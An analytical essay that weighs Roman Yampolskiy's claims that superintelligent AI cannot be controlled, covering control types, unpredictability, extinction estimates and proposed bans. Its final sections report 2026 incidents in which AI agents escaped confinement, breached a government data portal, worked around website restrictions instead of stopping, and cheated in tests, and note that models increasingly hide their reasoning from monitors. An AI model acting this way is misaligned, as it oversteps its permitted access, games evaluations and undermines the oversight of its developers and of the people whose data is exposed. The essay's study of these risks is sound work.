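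The claim that machines not designed to pursue human welfare "will come to destroy humanity" goes too far, because it assumes that a machine's goals place no limit on the resources it uses. Another argument is that goals favoring humans are a tiny part of all possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Today's models learn from human writing and human feedback, which probably makes some goals much likelier than others. Still, even a small chance of human extinction would be a strong ethical reason to restrict the research.

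Putting this into practice would be harder. Yampolskiy and Fox want review boards to decide whether each project is narrow or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI would face measures ranging from supervision to a complete ban. They give spellchecking as an example of harmless narrow research. Early language models, which predicted the next word, would have looked about as harmless, yet the same method led to the most general AI systems so far. In his 2012 survey, Yampolskiy wrote that governments were highly unlikely to pass a ban and that a rogue scientist could ignore it anyway.

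The other argument is that the machines themselves might suffer, particularly if engineers modeled them on humans. Some experiments on them would then be wrong, as the same experiments would be on people. But this wouldn't rule out research on systems that can't suffer, so the argument can't support a general objection to AGI research.

It is also hard to know which systems those are. Yampolskiy proposed showing a machine new optical illusions and checking whether it reports the same effects people do. That is weak evidence, since a machine could make the same errors in processing an image without experiencing anything. If machines can suffer, safety tests that put an AI under stress could be among the harmful experiments.

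### Safety work today

Current safety work has similar aims to the discipline Yampolskiy asked for, but weaker guarantees. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes AI safety as preventing unnecessarily harmful or risky behavior, and notes that some researchers reduce ethical behavior to obeying constraints. Yampolskiy would welcome the emphasis on safety, but he and Fox thought constraints had no value against a machine smart enough to bypass them. Developers now test their models for dangerous behavior before release, but they can't prove that a model will behave safely in every situation, let alone after thousands of rewrites.

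Machine ethics has also survived. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a road map for measuring the moral competence of language models, their ability to recognize what matters morally and judge accordingly. It recommends studying this ability separately from what models write in moral situations, much as Yampolskiy and Fox separated predicting moral answers from acting on them. Some developers train their models on written principles about honesty and avoiding harm, so part of today's safety work is the kind of machine ethics that Yampolskiy wanted to replace.

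## From safer AI to uncontrollable AI

Yampolskiy and Fox had wanted proofs of safety that would hold through thousands of upgrades, but by August 2018 Yampolskiy expected less. In his notes on their third conversation, Danaylov mentions "safer" AI instead of "safe" AI, a possible 9/11-type AI event, and the need for an AI emergency task force. The reasoning behind the seemingly modest change from "safe" to "safer" led Yampolskiy to conclude that nobody can control a superintelligence.

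### Failures that grow with capability

He had set out that reasoning two years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The paper lists AI failures since 1959, including an early-warning system that reported a nonexistent nuclear attack in 1983, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015, and a chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016. The paper concludes that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. An AGI could do everything that narrow systems do, so it could fail in all the same ways and in new ones. The paper predicts that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable.

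The list supports this only in part. Its most dangerous entry may be the false alarm of 1983, which came from a system with hardly any intelligence, so the damage a system can do depends on what it is connected to as well as how smart it is. The concentration of entries in the last few years doesn't show that individual systems had become less reliable, because companies were using far more AI by then.

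The more important argument compares AI safety with cybersecurity. After a data breach, a bank can issue new cards and fix the flaw. After a superintelligence fails, there might be nobody left to fix anything. The safety mechanism would therefore have to stop every attack, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think is unachievable because every security system eventually fails. They call this the "Fundamental Theorem of Security" and add that if a system hasn't failed yet, one should just wait longer. It isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense, since they don't prove it and no record of success could refute it. As evidence, they cite picked locks, escapes from maximum-security prisons and forged signatures. These examples show that some security systems of every kind fail, but not that every system eventually does.

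They also point out that laws, religion and education have never produced a reliably safe human. In September 2026, Yampolskiy said on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification that societies survive anyway because people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them. He said this would no longer hold for a machine far smarter than everyone.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018), which appeared in the month of the third interview, proposed keeping an AGI near human level by limiting its computing power and memory and perhaps giving it some human biases. It called more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the AGI could then keep its own copy of Wikipedia.

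### When a small risk becomes a certainty

A lot depends on the word "eventually", because a small yearly risk accumulates. Suppose a superintelligence has a 1% chance of causing a final disaster in any year that humanity reaches. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 years is then 0.99^100, or about 37%.

But the risk might not stay at 1%. If it halves every year, the yearly risks will never add up to more than 2%, and humanity has about a 98% chance of avoiding the disaster forever.

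| Yearly chance of disaster | Survival after 100 years | Survival after a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 87% |
| 1%, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% |

In the middle row, disaster is certain in the long run because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that humanity would still have good odds after a million years. So even if every safety system eventually fails, this might not matter much in practice.

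Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends on the risk not falling fast enough. He has reasons to expect this, since a superintelligence would keep learning, rewrite itself and interact with people who want to misuse it. But engineers would also be fixing flaws, possibly with the machine's help. The claim that no system is perfectly secure doesn't establish whether their fixes would reduce the risk fast enough.

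### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that it took him almost a decade to realize that he wasn't going to control "god-like super machines". He had reached much of that conclusion by 2016, when he and Spellchecker wrote that every step on the way to a friendly AI was impossible. He later tried to prove the conclusion, arguing in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2022.

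He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and distinguishes four kinds of control. In his example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop:

- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** the car guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
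- **Delegated control:** the car doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks a workout would be good for them.

His argument against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. This proves that no machine can carry out every possible order, but the proof has nothing to do with intelligence and doesn't show any danger. A calculator told to divide by zero displays an error and remains under its user's control. An AI could likewise reply that the order makes no sense. The car on the highway is a better objection to explicit control because it shows that literal obedience can kill people.

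Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so humans are out of control by definition. To show that this is also unsafe, Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better people. He objects that these improved people might be so different from us that serving them would amount to replacing us, and that they might even prefer humanity to die out. This shows only that delegation could go badly wrong. Yampolskiy himself wants an "undo" button, and people would keep a good deal of control if the AI reliably let them take their decision back.

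He gives no separate proof for implicit and aligned control, which he treats as compromises between the two extremes. He grants that people could trade some of an AI's capability for more control, and that the resulting system could be very useful with "only a limited degree of risk". This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that no safe design for a superintelligence exists. His argument supports the narrower claim that nobody can guarantee complete safety and complete control together.

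### Predicting a smarter mind

A machine is harder to control if nobody knows what it will do. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do this could also make the same decisions, and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof treats predicting a decision as the same ability as thinking of it. Strictly speaking they are different, since a person with unlimited time and paper could predict a program's decision by working through its instructions by hand, without understanding any of them. In practice this would be much too slow, so the conclusion is probably right.

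Unpredictability matters less for safety than it might seem. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make statistical predictions and often foresee outcomes. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. They could also expect it never to move a rook diagonally, because it chose only among legal moves. A safe superintelligence would need limits of this kind, and its designers wouldn't have to predict what it did within them. However, nobody has written rules against harming people that are as exact as the rules of chess.

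He also relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will behave in a certain way. If someone adds a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program, the new program does harm only if the original one finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this.

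CSER, a Cambridge research center, makes the usual objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to other researchers who had made a similar argument. As with Löb's theorem, the general limit doesn't stop engineers from proving things about their own program, which they can write to be easier to check. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

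Yampolskiy answered this objection in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), saying that developers were in many ways producing arbitrary programs, since perhaps 10% of AGI projects had a safety team. In 2024 he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that training a model was like watering a plant and then testing it to find out what had grown. That comparison describes current methods fairly and is a good reason to doubt any guarantee about today's models, but developers could adopt different methods.

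### Would less than full control be enough?

Lucas Perry, the host of the Future of Life Institute interview, suggested that perhaps nobody can be 100% certain about an AI, but a very high degree of certainty might be enough. This seems to me the central difficulty. Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would be bound to fail on its first day, even if it were right nearly every time. He said people accept occasional failures from ordinary software, but not when all of humanity is at stake.

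At that speed, a machine would make about 5 × 10^16 decisions in a century. If every decision carried the same independent risk of disaster, a 99% chance of surviving the century would require a risk below about 2 × 10^-19 per decision, which no amount of testing could establish.

However, as with the machine in his wireheading paper, few of the decisions would be dangerous, and designers could require human approval for those. Yampolskiy might answer that a superintelligence could reach a harmful result through steps that each looked harmless, or talk people into approving it. This serious worry is a prediction about the machine's behavior and doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect control.

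Yampolskiy also argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as smart, and would then need a controller of its own. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a way around this, which is to require an AI to prove that each action it recommends stays within limits humans have set, even if nobody understands how the AI thinks. Checking a proof takes far less intelligence than finding one. For example, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a major assumption about how hard some logic problems are, with a proof that a computer program had checked (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026).

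Extending this from mathematics to the world is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro think people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough. Yampolskiy quotes Ben Goertzel's objection that physicists keep revising the laws such a proof would assume, and human behavior is harder to model than physics.

Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says control is possible. That is reasonable when a company wants to build something that might kill everyone, but the lack of a solution doesn't prove that none exists. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in his paper, who says that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of how hard it is. The step from "full control is impossible" to "no adequate control is possible" is therefore unproved, though nobody has shown that adequate control is possible either.

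### The extinction estimate

Lex Fridman introduced Yampolskiy on his podcast in 2024 as someone who put the chance that AGI would destroy human civilization at "99.99 and many more nines percent". Fridman said that engineers building the most advanced systems usually gave figures of 1% to 20%. When he asked about the next hundred years, Yampolskiy gave no number and compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever made would have to work on the first try and stay free of bugs for a century or more.

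He told The Great Simplification in 2026 that the figure represents this impossibility and that the individual nines have no particular meaning. So it is more a way of saying "no chance of control" than a calculated probability, and it assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.

In his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy says that losing control of AI doesn't necessarily mean an existential risk, and he told Fridman that humans might survive like animals in a zoo. If the chance of losing control were 99% and half of those cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 50%. His argument that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do also makes the 99.99% estimate that it will kill everyone harder to defend.

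Fridman's main objection was that AI improves gradually, so people would notice new dangers and develop defenses. He couldn't see how a system that helps people write emails could be followed, without warning, by one that destroys civilization. Yampolskiy replied that developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, so it could become dangerous before they start testing. He agreed that defenders could keep up for a while, but thought the gap in intelligence would eventually be too large.

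Gradual progress is one of the best reasons to hope the yearly risk will fall, because it gives people time to learn from small failures. But this helps only if they act on what they learn, and Yampolskiy doubts they will. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that accidents work "like vaccines". After one that kills 12 people, he said, everyone sees that the world is still there and carries on. If he is right, even a 9/11-type AI event might not lead to the policy change one would expect.

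### The call for a permanent ban

Yampolskiy's view of a ban has changed more than his view of the danger. In 2016 he and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce one, since computers were getting cheaper and the first AGI might be built in somebody's garage. The 2022 paper recommended considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. By September 2026 he was saying on The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and that the ban on general superintelligence had to be permanent. Because he believes control is impossible, he doesn't think more time for research would help. He would still allow narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold.

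He now seems to think a ban is feasible. In the same interview he said that only the United States and China could train the most powerful models, and that their leaders should want a ban because a superintelligence would take away their power. So far, no lone inventor has built such a model in a garage. But he also said that the cost of using AI was falling fast, which would make a ban harder to enforce each year.

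A permanent ban is also a safety system that must never fail. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaks it, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century, the same as the superintelligence in the table. But this comparison somewhat understates the value of a ban, because one that failed after 50 years would still have given humanity 50 more years.

### The warnings of 2018 and the incidents of 2026

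Yampolskiy saw the events of 2026 as confirmation. He said on The Great Simplification that thousands of OpenAI agents had worked together for four months to break out of confinement, and that he had predicted this in 2012. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

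Anthropic had similar problems. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of these incidents was remotely comparable to 9/11, but they fit the 2016 prediction that failures become more serious as AI becomes more capable. The chatbot of 2016 could only insult people, while an agent in 2026 could break into a government system. It is less clear that AI is becoming less reliable, because people now use many more agents for many more tasks.

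Some of the strongest models do well in tests, so failure rates don't have to rise with capability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But such results may become harder to trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

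These incidents can't show whether a superintelligence would be controllable. People found out what the agents had done, sometimes months later, and could still respond. Yampolskiy's argument is about a machine that would leave them no chance to respond. The delays are still worrying, because a more capable system could do much more in three months.

New laws address part of this problem. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California has required incident reports within 15 days since January 2026, and New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

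Reporting rules differ from the emergency task force on Danaylov's list because a report doesn't stop anything by itself. Seventy-two hours could also be far too long if a superintelligence were already acting against people. But regular reports on today's systems could help researchers learn whether serious failures are becoming rarer relative to the number of agents in use.
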